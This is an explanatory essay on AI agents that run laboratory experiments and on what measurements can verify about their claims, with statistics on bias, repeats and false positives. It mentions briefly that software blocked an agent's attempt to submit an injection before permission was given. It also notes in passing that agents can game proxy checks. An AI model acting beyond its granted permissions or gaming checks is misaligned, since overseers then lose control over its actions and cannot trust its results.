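# AI agents that run physical experiments, and how far measurement can check their claims

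## How an AI agent runs a physical experiment

A laboratory agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses experimental steps and sends them to instruments or people to carry out. Many of these agents work inside a self-driving laboratory, a set of robots, instruments and software that chooses, runs and measures experiments in a repeating loop. These laboratories predate language models, and many still run without one. Researchers use them to raise reaction yields, make new solids and find better conditions for growing cells.

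People who work on these systems often call them grounded, because their claims are tested against nature rather than judged by another model. King (2026) makes a version of this argument in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, saying that nature may be hard to understand but is not an adversary trying to deceive the experimenter. Computer scientists would call the experiment an oracle, a source outside the agent that shows, though imperfectly, whether a claim is true. King also lists ways an honest experiment can mislead: software can compile a sound design incorrectly for the instrument, a robot can issue the intended command but fail physically, or a correct statistical analysis can address the wrong question.

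### From a typed request to a yield

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a known reaction to optimize. Two molecules of p-toluidine, a small aromatic compound, join through their nitrogen atoms to form the dye 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. The reaction needs an oxidant, a chemical that takes electrons from the starting material. Some oxidants do little, and others use up the p-toluidine but produce hardly any dye. The agent had to find which oxidant, and how much of it, produces the most dye.

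The agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 5, first proposed testing six oxidant systems from the laboratory's stock, each at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents (molecules of oxidant per molecule of p-toluidine). It added four controls, for a total of 28 wells on one plastic plate. A control is a sample whose correct result the experimenter knows or expects, so it shows whether the procedure works. Chemists reviewed the design.

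Before a machine can act on a line such as "permanganate, 4 equivalents", software has to convert it into a source vial, a volume, a target well and a pipetting speed. Each well held 2 micromoles of p-toluidine (0.1 mL at 20 millimoles per litre), so 4 equivalents meant 8 micromoles of permanganate. Written procedures often leave such details open. In *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, language models translated published syntheses into robot instructions, and "dropwise" became a ten-minute transfer. Instructions with correct syntax could still misrepresent the procedure, so the researchers also ran them through a simulation of the hardware.

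Next, a liquid handler, a robot that pipettes measured volumes, fills the wells. If the reaction needs heat, a heater holds the plate at the chosen temperature. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, people prepared the plate, and the agent took over at the measuring instrument.

That instrument combined chromatography and mass spectrometry. Chromatography carries a mixture through a column where different substances travel at different speeds, so they come out one after another. Mass spectrometry turns molecules into ions and measures their mass-to-charge ratio. Another detector recorded how much light each substance absorbed as it came out. Laboratories that make solids rely more on powder X-ray diffraction (XRD), which measures how a powder scatters X-rays. People or software then infer the powder's crystal structures from the scattering pattern.

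The output is a trace with peaks. Analysis code measures the area under the dye's peak and divides it by the area for an internal standard, a substance present in the same known amount in every sample, which corrects for differences in how much liquid the instrument drew. A calibration with pure dye converts the ratio into an amount. A standard procedure of this kind, which turns a property of a sample into a number, is an assay. The last step is the yield, the amount of wanted product as a percentage of the most that could have formed. Two molecules of p-toluidine make one of dye, so 2 micromoles can give at most 1 micromole:

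yield = 100% × 2 × (moles of dye) / (moles of p-toluidine at the start)

A well with 0.5 micromoles of dye has a yield of 50%.

When a result file arrived, a background program reactivated the agent, which read the new data alongside the old and chose what to measure next. This is a closed loop, in which the measured result of one experiment determines the next without a person deciding. The loop in this study was narrow because the agent chose only which finished reaction to inject into the instrument, not which reaction to make. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, so the agent could choose only the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat.

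### Choosing the next trial

Before language models, the planner in most self-driving laboratories was a Bayesian optimiser, and it often still is. A Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of every untried condition, with a margin of uncertainty. It then chooses the condition that scores highest on a measure such as expected improvement, E[max(0, f(x) − f*)]. This is the average amount by which f(x), the outcome of condition x, would beat the best result so far, f*, with shortfalls counted as zero.

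A language model takes in the goal and the record of past trials as text, then proposes a trial. It can draw on any chemistry in its training data. It can also write and run code to fit the data, but it doesn't have to.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners, Claude Opus 5 and a Bayesian optimiser, on the same machine. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, a plate reader measured the mixture's absorbance at three wavelengths, and the planner had 48 attempts to match a target. The prompt to Claude described the task only as inputs x and outputs y, without mentioning dyes. Claude matched the three targets within measurement error after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures, while the optimiser needed 21 and 34 for the first two and missed the third. However, each planner had only one run at each target, and some of the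 gap may come from how they started. The optimiser picked its first 12 mixtures at random, while Claude began with an equal blend and the four pure liquids. Claude matched two of the targets in fewer mixtures than the optimiser used for its random picks.

Language models and Bayesian optimisers also work well together. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote and supervised a Bayesian optimisation campaign, stepping in only when progress needed interpretation. On a robot that runs reactions in flowing liquid, the yield rose from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments in five days. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes a smaller demonstration, in which the typed instruction to "optimize the mobile liquid handler accuracy in 60 trials" was enough to start a loop where a Bayesian optimiser tuned six pipetting settings.

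An agent's search strategy depends on the limits people set for it. Liu and colleagues replayed their finished plate through a surrogate, which is a simulator, trained model or table of past results that provides results in place of a new experiment. With tight budgets, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one run where the budget allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well at the 21st.

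### Five claims about one well

In the physical campaign, the agent ranked well E4, which used 4 equivalents of permanganate, as the best. A result like this depends on up to five kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence.

The execution claim is that machines and people carried out the planned operations. All 28 wells went through the instrument, but only 26 gave usable data, and the agent flagged the other two, B2 and C4, as possible failed sample transfers. A gross transfer failure leaves a visible gap in the data, but a well that received half its permanganate would still produce a clean trace, even though the wrong experiment had been run. The study relies on the people who filled the plate to have added the oxidant to E4 correctly.

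The reading claim is that the instrument's value is accurate for that sample, which can be false even if the operations happened. Liu and colleagues estimated a relative uncertainty of about 13%. The best wells of three other oxidant systems gave between 6.8% and 8.2% of E4's response. Those three are too close together to rank, but E4's response was about twelve times the highest of them, a difference much larger than the uncertainty. A separate integration of the same traces in the vendor's software gave 7.4% to 8.2%. That agreement is a good check on the peak areas, but it could not have detected a bad injection, because both calculations start from the same trace. Nobody ran any reaction twice, so it is unknown how much E4's response would vary if someone prepared it again.

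The identity claim is that the reading shows a particular substance, structure or effect, here that the peak is 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. An accurate peak area does not establish this. The agent found an ion at a mass-to-charge ratio of 211, which fits the dye plus one proton but would also fit any other molecule with the same formula. Three chemists judged the assignment consistent with the expected product. The team got stronger evidence from a separately synthesised sample of the dye, which came off the column and broke up in the mass spectrometer in the same way. About 1% of carbon atoms are the heavier isotope carbon-13, so an ion with 14 carbons has a companion peak one unit higher at roughly 15% of its height. In the weakest wells the measured ratios did not fit this pattern, which revealed a carbon-rich impurity leaving the column with the dye. Even an accurate reading there could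 overstate the amount of dye, so the agent reported those values as upper bounds. Qin and colleagues' food colouring experiment has a simpler form of the same weakness, because two different mixtures can match at all three measured wavelengths and differ at all the others.

A novelty claim says that nobody knew the result before, or that it improves on what was known. Evidence for it has to come from the literature, because measurements from the plate can't show what was already known. Liu and colleagues claim very little novelty. The reaction is old, and they say only that, to their knowledge, nobody had run this particular screen in a self-driving laboratory. Permanganate outperformed five alternatives on one plate, and E4 could be the best of the 28 wells without being the best known way to make the dye.

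The mechanism claim is about why the result occurred. The hypochlorite systems consumed nearly all the p-toluidine but gave far less dye than permanganate, so the starting material must have ended up as something other than dye. The oxidant may have reacted with the dye after it formed, or it may have diverted the p-toluidine earlier. A single measurement at the end of each reaction can't distinguish between these explanations. That would take other experiments, such as sampling the mixture as the reaction proceeds or adding hypochlorite to pure dye. An agent can write a fluent explanation for the ranking without running any of them, and a correct ranking doesn't show that the explanation is true.

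### From robot scientists to language models

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, dates the first published closed loop for optimising a chemical reaction to 1988. That system used a robotic arm and a light-absorption detector. King's Robot Scientist programme, which published its first results in 2004, aimed at reasoning as well as search. Its machine Adam chose experiments to decide between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, and the later machine Eve screened compounds for drug discovery. King credits Eve with establishing the architecture of the self-driving laboratory, which overstates its role somewhat because the 1988 platform already ran a closed loop.

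In 2020 Burger, Cooper and colleagues used a mobile robot, about 1.75 m tall and weighing about 430 kg, to run experiments in a conventional laboratory. *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application* reports that it moved between eight workstations, weighing solids, dispensing liquids and carrying samples to a gas chromatograph. The aim was to improve a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction, for producing hydrogen. There were ten quantities to adjust, too many to try every combination, so a Bayesian optimiser guided the search. The robot completed 688 experiments, over eight days according to *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering*. The optimiser used no chemical theory, and it produced a recipe and a measured rate but no explanation of why the recipe worked. Language models began to be used in this process in 2023,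 in systems such as Coscientist that could search the web, write code and operate laboratory hardware.

An agent that controls several instruments needs a common way to address them, since each manufacturer supplies its own software. SiLA 2, a standard for connecting laboratory instruments, has existed since 2018. On 27 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, designed for AI agents (Forlini 2026, in Fortune). Anthropic describes a driver, software that sits between a computer and a device and represents the device's functions as simple commands, such as "read" or "write" for a temperature. Users add notes in ordinary language about anything the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file for the agent, which lists what the device can measure, what can be adjusted and which safety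 limits apply. When a task is too fast or too long for the agent to reason through each step, the agent writes a script that controls the devices.

There is little evidence on safety so far. *Model Hardware Standard*, by the software company noze, summarises a trial at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers provoked six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Anthropic had not published the specification by the end of August. Even when a pump stays within its limits, the liquid may not behave as expected. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors from foaming protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs.

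### How much runs without people

Several authors have proposed scales of autonomy, but the same number means different things on different scales. King uses six levels, from 0 to 5, and places a system at level 3 if it runs its own loop but people fix the question and the set of options. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels and grades a system by the outermost feedback loop that it closes without a mandatory human step. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) borrows the five levels used for self-driving cars and places Adam and A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials in Berkeley, at level IV, "high autonomy". A list of which steps people did and which the system did is more informative than any of these grades.

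Qin and colleagues' colour-mixing machine ran six campaigns of about four hours each without anyone touching it, on a task that used four harmless liquids and one instrument. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the agent went at most 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, and in that time it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. People had set the limits beforehand and had to switch on the agent's access. Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including an injection it tried to submit before anyone had given permission. Möller and colleagues' chemistry robot would not start until a technician on site had certified which vial stood where, an execution claim that the software could not check itself.

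At the quantum-computing company QuEra, an agent tuned a laser through 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, according to noze, although other experiments there sat idle all night because the agent had stopped to wait for human confirmation. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to the end of August 2026 and concluded that self-driving laboratories had been shown to be feasible within narrow bounds, but had not been shown to be reliable when left alone in open conditions. This seems right, and A-Lab's daily operation supports it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how A-Lab's robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night, using each result to guide the next experiment, until a rack jams or a powder runs out. Then the work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from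 bed and looks for the fault through the laboratory's cameras. By day the staff refine the machines and decide what to test next.

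## What a measurement can and cannot settle, in theory

The argument for calling a laboratory agent grounded is that its measurements are independent of its predictions. When a language model grades its own answer, the flaw that caused a mistake can also keep it from detecting the mistake. A light detector's signal depends on the sample and the instrument, not on how confident or well written the agent's prediction was. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. One of their examples is a self-driving laboratory that varied the composition and processing of thin films to find the ones that carried electric charge best. If the optimiser predicted that a film would conduct well and the measurement showed otherwise, the loop dropped that film without anyone having to judge whether the prediction sounded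 plausible.

Although the reading is independent of the agent, the agent chooses the samples, often writes the analysis code, and summarises the results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, advises researchers to base conclusions on raw data rather than on a model's interpretation, because language models tend to mistake errors for signals and overrate mediocre results.

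### Ranking the ways to check a claim

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by soundness (whether a claim that passes the check must be true) and resistance to gaming (how hard it is for an agent to pass the check without being right). The table gives their ranking and a weakness of each check.

| Rank | Check | Example | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not match the intended claim |
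| 2 | Executable tests, or rewards for checked steps | Coding agents | The program may fail on other inputs |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Self-driving laboratories | The instruments may miss the difference that matters |
| 4 | Citations to sources | Literature research | A real source may not support the conclusion |
| 5 | Learned reward or other proxy | Closed loops in software | The agent may satisfy the proxy without doing the task |
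| 6 | Expert judgement | People working with AI | The agent's framing may sway the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Groups of agents | The agents may share the same error |
| 8 | The model's own judgement | Models as judges | The model may favour its own work or longer answers |

Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But a proof needs starting assumptions, and in experimental science some of those have to be measurements. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (G., 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes scientific arguments for Lean to check. Experimental results enter these arguments as assumptions that the model proposes and a person accepts. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from an assumption such as "the yield was 50%", but not whether the yield was in fact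 50%.

Software tests rank above experiments partly because their results are less noisy. A test shows what a program does with a given input, and running it again normally gives the same answer, whereas a reading from a real sample contains errors. Experiments rank above expert opinion because people are easier to sway than instruments, although an expert can consider far more than one instrument can measure.

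The third rank seems too generous to simulators. A simulator can only derive results from the equations and data people built into it, while a real reaction can contradict all of them. Ding and colleagues are wary of simulators trained on data, because these can make wrong predictions with high confidence about cases unlike any in their training set. Their survey also focuses on computational research and uses physical laboratories as a comparison.

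The ranking applies to individual claims, so one system can have several ranks. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs telescopes. Follow-up observations test its decision about where to look, which puts that decision at rank 3, but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of a spectrum, which puts that at rank 6 or lower. A laboratory agent's claims also differ in rank. Measurement can directly check the reading, and can check identity as far as the instruments can tell the candidates apart. A claim of novelty depends on published sources, which puts it at rank 4, and an untested explanation of the mechanism rests only on the model's own judgement, which puts it at rank 8. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the others seem more credible.

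### Bias, noise and repeats

Even the reading claim needs some care. Suppose a sample has a true value μ, such as a yield of 50%. A simple model of the i-th reading is

y_i = μ + b + ε_i

Here b is the bias, an error that is the same in every reading, and ε_i is random noise, which changes from one reading to the next and averages to zero over many readings. A faulty calibration adds bias, while small variations in how much liquid the instrument draws add noise.

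The average of n readings is μ + b plus the average noise. If the noise in each reading is independent of the rest and has a standard deviation (typical size) of σ, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging four readings halves the noise, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth, but the bias stays at b however many readings there are. The typical total error is therefore √(b² + σ²/n).

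If yield measurements are biased 3 percentage points too high and each reading has 5 points of random noise, the typical error is 5.8 points for one reading, 3.9 for the average of four, and 3.2 for the average of twenty-five. If the true yield is 50%, the average of a hundred readings will be near 53%, with only half a point of noise. An agent that judged accuracy by how closely the readings agreed would be very confident in the wrong yield.

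An error acts as a bias when the step that causes it isn't repeated. Suppose that preparing a reaction adds 5 points of noise and injecting it into the instrument adds 2. Ten injections from one well still leave an error of about 5.0 points, because all ten share that well's preparation error. Two separately prepared wells with one injection each reduce the error to 3.8 points, with a fifth of the injections. In Liu and colleagues' dye campaign, nobody prepared any reaction twice, so extra injections could have reduced only the injection error, which is the smaller of the two in this example.

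If a detector adds the same 3 points to every well, the error cancels when a planner compares two wells, and the ranking is still correct. The error doesn't cancel when it varies between samples, as it did in that campaign's weakest wells, where an impurity left the column together with the dye. A planner that searches for high readings can then favour conditions that inflate the reading over conditions that produce a higher yield.

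### When half the positives are false

Screens for new drugs or catalysts often turn a reading into a yes or no. How much to trust a positive result then depends on how rare real successes are. Suppose a screen tests 1,000 candidates, of which 50 (5%) truly work. The assay detects 90% of these, giving 45 true positives. It also wrongly passes 5% of the other 950, giving about 47.5 false positives on average. Only about 49% of the positives (45 out of 92.5) are therefore correct, even though the assay classifies about 95% of all candidates correctly.

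In general, if p is the share of candidates that work, s the share of those that the assay catches, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly passes, then

P(works, given a positive) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

A positive result from the same assay would be correct about 95% of the time if half of the candidates worked, but only about 15% of the time if 1% of them did. This matters for agents that propose many speculative candidates, because a positive result is less likely to be correct when the candidate was unlikely to work in the first place.

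A second test makes a positive result much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. On average, 40.5 of the 50 working candidates would pass both tests, along with about 2.4 of the 950 others, so about 94% of the candidates that pass both would work.

If all the false positives instead come from one lasting cause, such as compounds that glow at the wavelength the detector measures, they will recur in the repeat. A repeat that shares all the errors of the first test passes the same 92.5 candidates, and a positive is still right only 49% of the time. Most real cases fall between these extremes. If half of the false positives had a lasting cause and the other errors were independent, a candidate that tested positive twice would be a true positive about 62% of the time. To reach 94%, the second test has to fail for different reasons from the first.

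### The best of 96

Choosing the highest of many readings tends to overestimate the true value, even when the instrument has no bias. Suppose a plate holds 96 different conditions that all have a true yield of 20%, and the measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest reading will on average be about 2.49 standard deviations above the true value, so the best condition will appear to yield about 32% although it is no better than the rest. A fresh preparation of that condition would give 20% on average.

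In the 1960s, particle physicists looked for new particles by plotting the number of events at each mass and searching for bumps above a smooth background. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), their informal standard was a bump of three standard deviations, which has a 0.27% chance of appearing by luck in any single bin of a graph. But physicists were drawing so many graphs each year that some bumps of this size were likely to appear by luck, so they raised the standard to four standard deviations, which has a 0.0064% chance per bin. Across 1,000 independent bins, the chance of at least one bump appearing by luck is about 93% under the first standard and 6% under the second.

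A self-driving laboratory can run hundreds of trials and report the best result, so a reader needs to know how many trials it ran and how far the best result was ahead of the others. On Liu and colleagues' plate, well E4's roughly twelvefold lead is far too large to come from picking the luckiest of 28 readings.

### What a failed experiment leaves open

A negative result cannot by itself show that a hypothesis is false. In the early twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because predicting a result also requires assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the surroundings. Suppose a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to A_k together imply that a product will appear, and it doesn't. It follows only that at least one of H, A₁, …, A_k is false.

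In Duhem's best-known example, Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light would travel faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Many people thought this had disproved the particle theory, but Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles, and someone determined to keep the particles could have changed those assumptions instead. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each piece.

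Duhem thought the problem was less severe in physiology and some branches of chemistry, where researchers could reason directly from what they saw. But he noted that a chemist who uses a thermometer relies on the physics behind it. Laboratory agents observe almost everything through instruments. If an instrument detects no dye in a well, the oxidant may be useless, but the stock solution may also have decomposed, the pipette may have drawn air, or the analysis code may have searched for the peak at the wrong time.

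Scientists who blamed an assumption rather than the theory have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not following the orbit Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers tried the same approach and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

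The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that a change can be logically possible without being reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply incomplete, because Quine thought the standards of reasonableness could be revised too. But Laudan's point is more useful in a laboratory, where researchers often know roughly how frequently pumps clog and stocks go bad, and can use this to judge what is probably at fault.

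Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a reaction gives no product if any of six supporting assumptions fails, and that each assumption holds 98% of the time, independently of the others. At least one will fail in about 11% of experiments. If a chemist was 90% sure that the reaction works, finding no product should lower that only to about 51%, because a failed assumption is about as likely an explanation as a reaction that doesn't work. If the chemist gave the reaction only a 10% chance of working, the same result should lower that to about 1%. An agent that discards every reaction after one failure is therefore most likely to be wrong about the reactions it had most reason to expect to work.

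Successful results also leave something open, because several explanations can fit the same data. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 can't have bought six oranges, but might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, a yield rules out mechanisms that would have produced a different amount, but leaves every other mechanism possible, including those nobody has thought of.

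### How anyone knows the instrument works

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that checking the instrument to settle where the fault lies can become circular. In the 1970s he was studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of high-powered laser. As he told Jomisko (2013), in *Harry's Code*, anyone could test one of these lasers by pointing it at a lump of concrete, which would smoke if the laser worked. He then turned to detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in gravity that Einstein's theory predicts, and there nobody knew whether a good detector should be finding any.

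People judge whether a result is correct by whether it came from a good instrument, but they judge whether an instrument is good by whether it gives correct results. When the correct result is unknown, they cannot make either judgement without first making the other. Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress.

His main case was the physicist Joseph Weber, who hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and looked for vibrations caused by gravitational waves. According to Feiten's summary of Collins's account in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed in 1969 to be detecting about seven peaks a day, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and his own critics found fault with five. Scientists told Collins in interviews that they also judged the experiments by the experimenter's reputation, personality and university, among other things. Collins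 concluded that the community had settled the matter through a kind of negotiation, not by evidence alone.

Allan Franklin, who studies the history and philosophy of physics, replied in works including *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on experiment summarises the evidence for his view. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs, and had found nothing even when they analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method. They had also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, whereas Weber's method failed to find such pulses. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors, and he had once reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. This is strong evidence against Weber's claim, and it doesn't depend on knowing beforehand whether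 gravitational waves were reaching the Earth.

Collins replied that calibration assumes the known signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown one. He accepted that this assumption is usually too trivial for anyone to notice, but one researcher objected that an electrical pulse at one end of a bar is different from a wave acting on the whole bar. Franklin maintains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics experiments. The two positions are closer than they look. The regress is a serious threat when an effect is new and there is nothing similar to compare it with, but a minor one when the instrument can measure something familiar first.

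### How far controls, calibration and second methods reach

Most chemistry is closer to the laser than to the gravitational-wave detector, because a laboratory can test its equipment on cases where it already knows the answer. Many reactions have well-known yields, and suppliers sell many compounds in pure form.

When a positive control gives the signal it should, the steps it shares with the other samples probably worked. In the example of the empty well, suppose the control shares four of the six assumptions, such as a working heater and detector, and confirms all four. Two possible faults remain, and the chance that the reaction works after all drops from about 51% to 26%. The control can't rule out a fault limited to the empty well, such as a blocked pipette tip. A negative control, which should give no signal, checks for false positives caused by contamination or by a detector that responds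 to the solvent.

Calibration tests whether the instrument gives the right value for a known sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new spectrometer, which physicists can check by measuring hydrogen's well-known spectral lines. Calibration can remove much of the bias b if b is the same for the known sample and the unknown one. Pure dye in clean solvent may behave differently from dye in a crude reaction mixture. To test for this, chemists can add a measured amount of pure dye to the mixture and see whether the reading rises by the right amount. The philosopher Ian Hacking defended microscopes with a similar argument. If someone injects fluid into a cell or stains it, and the image changes as they predicted, they have more reason to trust the image.

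Calibration is weakest for the discoveries that would be most interesting. A chemist who makes a known dye can buy a reference sample, but someone who makes a new material has nothing identical to compare it with. They have to compare it with similar materials or a calculated pattern, and then argue that the resemblance is close enough.

An independent method can help when there is no reference. Hacking noted that biologists saw the same dense bodies in cells through several kinds of microscope, including electron and fluorescence microscopes. These instruments rely on different physics and have different errors, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. In the measurement model, each method has its own bias, and close agreement suggests that the biases are small, though they could also just be equal. Two instruments that analyse the same contaminated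 sample will agree, and both may measure it accurately even though it isn't what the agent thinks it is. Ding and colleagues discuss work by Ament and colleagues, who combined optical and structural measurements to identify a form of bismuth oxide that is normally unstable at room temperature. Ding and colleagues point out that even a combined check like this can assign the wrong structure if none of the instruments can detect the feature that distinguishes it from the right one.

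These methods support claims about execution, reading and identity, but they do little for novelty or mechanism.

### Repeating an experiment or trying a new one

Every control and repeat uses a well that could have held a new condition. Suppose a laboratory can afford 96 wells. The true yields of the conditions it might try vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each reading has 5 points of noise. The laboratory picks the condition with the highest average reading. If both the yields and the noise follow the bell curve, the average outcomes in this invented case are:

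| Use of 96 wells | Measured yield of the winner | True yield of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 96 conditions, once each | 37.6% | 28.8% |
| 48 conditions, twice each | 33.7% | 29.1% |
| 24 conditions, four times each | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| 12 conditions, eight times each | 28.6% | 27.7% |

The first three plans find almost equally good conditions but overstate the result by very different amounts. Only half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real with one well per condition, compared with 80% with four. Someone who only wants a good recipe can therefore use nearly all the wells to test new conditions, but the first plan's yield figure is too inflated to publish as it stands.

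Repeats also help the search more when measurements are noisier. If the noise were 15 points instead of 5, the winner from 24 conditions tested four times each would have an average true yield of 25.4%, compared with 23.9% for the winner from 96 conditions tested once each.

A two-stage plan avoids most of the conflict. The laboratory tests 92 conditions once each, then prepares the winner again in the last four wells. This lowers the winner's expected true yield by less than 0.1 points. The average of the four new wells has 2.5 points of noise, and selection does not inflate it as long as it excludes the winner's original reading.

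A planner won't necessarily repeat a measurement unprompted. Expected improvement, the score that many Bayesian optimisers use, is zero for a repeated condition if the statistical model treats readings as exact, because a known outcome can't beat the best result so far. People have to include noise in the model or reserve wells for repeats. If the main worry is bias, more repeats on the same instrument won't help, and the laboratory would do better to measure the best condition by a different method.

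## Coscientist and ChemCrow: first demonstrations with language models

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and by the end of April two research groups had posted preprints about systems that used it to run chemistry on robots. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) presented Coscientist, built at Carnegie Mellon University with a co-author at the company Emerald Cloud Lab. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) presented ChemCrow, built by chemists and engineers at EPFL in Switzerland, the University of Rochester and IBM.

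Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence of what agents can do today. The two papers are still useful examples for learning how to read such work. Both present laboratory measurements, expert opinion and computer tests side by side, and readers can easily assume that every claim about the system is as well supported as the best-checked one.

### Writing robot code from a manual

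Coscientist's central component was a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner. A user typed a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions", and the Planner answered with one of four commands. GOOGLE passed a question to a second language model, which searched the web, read the pages and returned an answer. PYTHON ran code, for example to calculate volumes, in an isolated container where a faulty program could not harm the user's computer. DOCUMENTATION looked up equipment manuals. EXPERIMENT sent finished code to a machine or gave a written procedure to a person. Software added the output of each command to the conversation, and the Planner chose the next command. If its code failed, the Planner could read the error and try again.

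The Planner needed the manuals because GPT-4's training data did not cover all the equipment. The main robot was the Opentrons OT-2, a liquid handler programmed in Python. Its heater–shaker module came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers therefore used another model to turn each section of the manual into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the Planner sent a query about how to heat and shake a mixture, software turned the query into an embedding too, found the sections of the manual with the closest embeddings and returned them. The Planner could then use the commands in them.

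Emerald Cloud Lab, whose customers operate its instruments remotely, was harder because it has its own programming language, which GPT-4 had never learned. Software first searched the laboratory's 114 experiment functions for the one that fitted the request. A separate copy of GPT-4 then summarized that function's documentation, and the Planner used the summary to write the instruction.

### How the researchers judged the six tasks

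The first of Coscientist's six tasks was to write syntheses for seven common compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen. Boiko and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest pass, and acknowledged that the scoring was subjective. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four of the compounds. It was also the only system to pass on ibuprofen, but on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid it did worse than some models without web search.

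These scores measure how good the plans looked to people who know chemistry, not whether they work. For example, making nitroaniline by adding a nitro group directly to aniline looks sensible on paper, but in practice it gives a mixture that contains very little of the wanted product. Whether such a plan passes can depend on whether the rater knows this.

The second task was to find the right information in documentation, and the researchers could check the answers against that documentation. Coscientist found suitable functions for every request they tried, and a search for a solvent in a catalogue of 1,110 samples returned all the relevant entries.

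For the third task, Coscientist wrote code for Emerald Cloud Lab to analyse a caffeine sample by liquid chromatography. The laboratory's own software filled in details such as the type of column. The code ran without errors, but a person looking at the results noticed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample. No software test would have caught this failure, because the instruction was correct and the problem occurred when the instrument carried it out.

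The fourth task was to control the liquid handler through detailed commands. The researchers asked for simple patterns in food colouring on a 96-well plate, such as a red cross, a blue diagonal or colour in every other row, and judged the results by eye. The patterns closely matched the requests. Looking is a nearly perfect check for this kind of claim, because the requests were about where the colour should appear, which anyone can see on the plate.

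The fifth task combined several instruments and sources of information. One version again used coloured liquids, with red, yellow and blue in three separate wells, and Coscientist had to find out which colour was where. It prepared small samples, requested a measurement of how much light they absorbed at each wavelength, and wrote code to find each sample's absorption peak. Its answer was correct, which the researchers could confirm because they already knew where each colour was. However, Coscientist needed human help to interpret the data, in the form of a prompt telling it to think through how different colours absorb light.

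### The cross-coupling run

The other version of the fifth task involved real cross-coupling reactions, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-containing molecules. A Suzuki reaction joins an aryl halide, here a benzene ring carrying iodine, bromine or chlorine, to a boronic acid. A Sonogashira reaction joins an aryl halide to a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond. Chemists had used both reactions for decades before Coscientist.

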